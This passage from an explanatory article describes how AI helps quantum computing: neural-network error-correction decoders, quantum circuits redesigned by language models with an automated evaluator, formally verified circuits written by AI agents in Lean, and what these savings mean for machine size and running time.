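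At 15 microseconds per gate, the 340 million gates needed to calculate one energy would take 85 minutes, so one machine could calculate about 6,000 energies a year. Many chemistry models train on millions of examples, but a few thousand very accurate examples could correct a model where its other training data are worst. Each calculation would take about 1.4 billion T gates, slightly more than IBM's planned Blue Jay could run.

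### AI decoders

AI is already more useful to quantum computing than quantum computing is to AI. For example, some decoders use AI to interpret an error-correcting code's checks.

A neural-network decoder takes in the check results from each cycle and estimates the probability that the logical qubit has flipped. A simulator can generate millions of training examples in which the true errors are known. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit (2024) trained first on simulated data and then on a smaller amount of data from a real chip. This let it learn effects that simple error models leave out, such as interference between neighbouring qubits. It made 6% fewer errors than a very accurate but slow earlier method, and 30% fewer than a fast one.

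AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip. Its 2025 successor decodes surface codes up to distance 11 in under a microsecond per cycle, but Gidney's design for breaking RSA needs distance 25. Trapped-ion machines leave more time for decoding, and the neural-network decoders for Helios already run faster than the machine produces results.

In April 2026 Mikhail Lukin, Susanne Yelin and colleagues described a neural-network decoder that achieved error rates up to 17 times lower than existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026). If Willow's surface code gained the full factor of 17, it could reach an error rate of 10^-12 at distance 57 instead of 63, with 18% fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. The saving is modest because most of the reduction in the error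 rate still has to come from the size of the code.

Lukin's team has $12 million from the US Department of Energy to train models to identify which errors matter for a particular scientific problem, and to design codes and decoders for those errors.

### Circuits designed by language models

AI is also redesigning the programs that quantum computers will run. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (2026), Gu, Kemeny and colleagues at Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra asked Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 to improve eight routines.

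These routines are hard to design because a quantum circuit can't just overwrite its intermediate results. Leftover results stay entangled with the answer and disturb later steps. The circuit either keeps them, which takes qubits, or reverses the calculation that produced them, which takes gates.

The model wrote each design as a Python program. A separate program, the evaluator, checked the design on sample inputs and scored it by multiplying its number of Toffoli gates by its number of qubits. It sent the score and any errors back to the model, which used them to revise the design. *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026) explains why an ordinary computer can run the check. The circuits use only gates that turn one string of bits into another, possibly with a change of sign, so the evaluator can follow one string at a time instead of 2^n amplitudes.

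Seven of the eight designs used both fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published ones. The number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates fell by factors ranging from 4.1, for a chemistry routine, to more than 9,100, for a decoder used in decoded quantum interferometry. That decoder went from about 190,000 qubits to 2,395, so its gate count must have fallen about 115-fold.

The eighth task was modular inversion, which takes up most of the work of adding points on an elliptic curve. The inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Finding an inverse involves a choice of operation at each step, and a reversible circuit normally has to store every choice. After 53 hours, the model had found a formula that recovers the choices from the numbers left at the end. Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán* reports that the model's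 first rules worked on small numbers but failed at 256 bits. The model then derived better ones, and the team checked the main mathematical claims in Lean.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The table compares one of the new point-addition circuits with earlier ones by Luo and colleagues and by Schrottenloher.

| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Qubits × gates (billions) |
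|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 | 58.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 935 | 4.01 | 3.7 |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The new circuit has one-seventeenth as many gates as Luo's but uses 12% more qubits. Schrottenloher's circuit scores better than both on gates and qubits combined, but it needs 55% more qubits than the new one. The search produced a family of circuits, so others in it may score better.

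Some designs also save resources by accepting rare failures. For another decoder in the same optimisation method, the model replaced a worst-case reserve of 665 temporary qubits with one of 19. In 403 million simulations, about one case in 10,000 needed more than 19, according to *Claude Mythos 5 самостоятельно разработал квантовые схемы* (2026). Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* notes that the 19 qubits are only this reserve, not the whole computer's memory.

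The researchers still guided the model. In early experiments it tended to abandon its own improvements and return to well-known methods, so they made it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally prompted it to search more widely. None of the eight circuits has run on quantum hardware, though much simpler AI-designed circuits have, including some from Quantinuum, Nvidia and Pfizer for molecules, as The Quantum Insider's *Researchers* (2026) reports.

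### Circuits with proofs

Testing a quantum program on sample inputs can miss rare mistakes, and it works only for circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits by requiring proofs. Researchers at Google wrote a precise statement of what each program had to do. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then wrote the program, stated the resources it needs, and proved in Lean that both were correct. A separate checker confirmed that the agents hadn't changed the researchers' statement to make it easier to satisfy. The agents shared results and failed approaches on a wiki and criticised one another's ideas at scheduled conferences.

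The table gives the cost as logical qubits multiplied by T gates.

| Calculation | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a common subroutine | over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | over 290 times |
| Alpha particle slowing down in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Energies of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

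Most of the arcsine gain came from the quicker kind of search, in which an ordinary computer could test the circuits. Moving to proofs and a wider choice of gates then reduced the resources needed by another 11%. The fusion problem had no such shortcut. The agents' main idea was to describe the electrons by position instead of momentum. At most two electrons can share a point in space, so the program no longer has to allow for more than that. This change cut the number of simulation steps 12.8-fold, although each step takes 1.42 times as many gates.

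### What cheaper circuits mean for the machine

Reducing the combined measure of qubits and gates tenfold rarely makes the machine ten times smaller, because using fewer gates mostly shortens the running time. For example, an attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key that processes the 512 exponent bits in groups of 16 needs 32 point additions, or about 128 million Toffoli gates with the new circuit. Google's smaller design for the whole attack uses 90 million gates and 1,200 logical qubits. Using the new circuit, with about 935 logical qubits, would lower Google's limit of 500,000 physical qubits to roughly 390,000 but raise the running time from 23 minutes to 32.

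The cut from 190,000 qubits to 2,395, by contrast, turns an unrealistic machine into one of roughly the size that companies plan for the 2030s. But decoded quantum interferometry is recent, and people had probably spent little time optimising that decoder. The smallest gain was in chemistry, where many groups had already spent years reducing the computing resources required.

A reduction in one routine's gates also has a smaller effect on the whole program. If a routine uses 80% of a program's gates and its gate count falls by a factor of 12, the program's total falls by a factor of only 3.75. The gate count of the other interferometry decoder fell by a factor of about 12. If that decoder accounts for nearly all of the 5.7 million Toffoli gates in Google's estimate for the polynomial problem, the total would fall to about half a million. The problem would then be a realistic candidate for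 the first error-corrected machines, which Shirobokov's team expects will run about a million operations.

The fusion calculation is still far out of reach. It needs 4,338 logical qubits, down from 5,650, and about 100 billion T gates for each of 500 runs. If the gates run one after another at 15 microseconds each, all 500 runs would take 25 years, down from about 230.

Improvements in circuits, codes and decoders can be combined. Lupa.cz reports that the latest version of Iceberg Quantum's Pinnacle design would need about 72,000 physical qubits and 3.7 days to break RSA-2048, partly because it uses dense codes and a decoder that takes about four microseconds per cycle. The February version would have needed just under 100,000 qubits and about a month at the same physical error rate.
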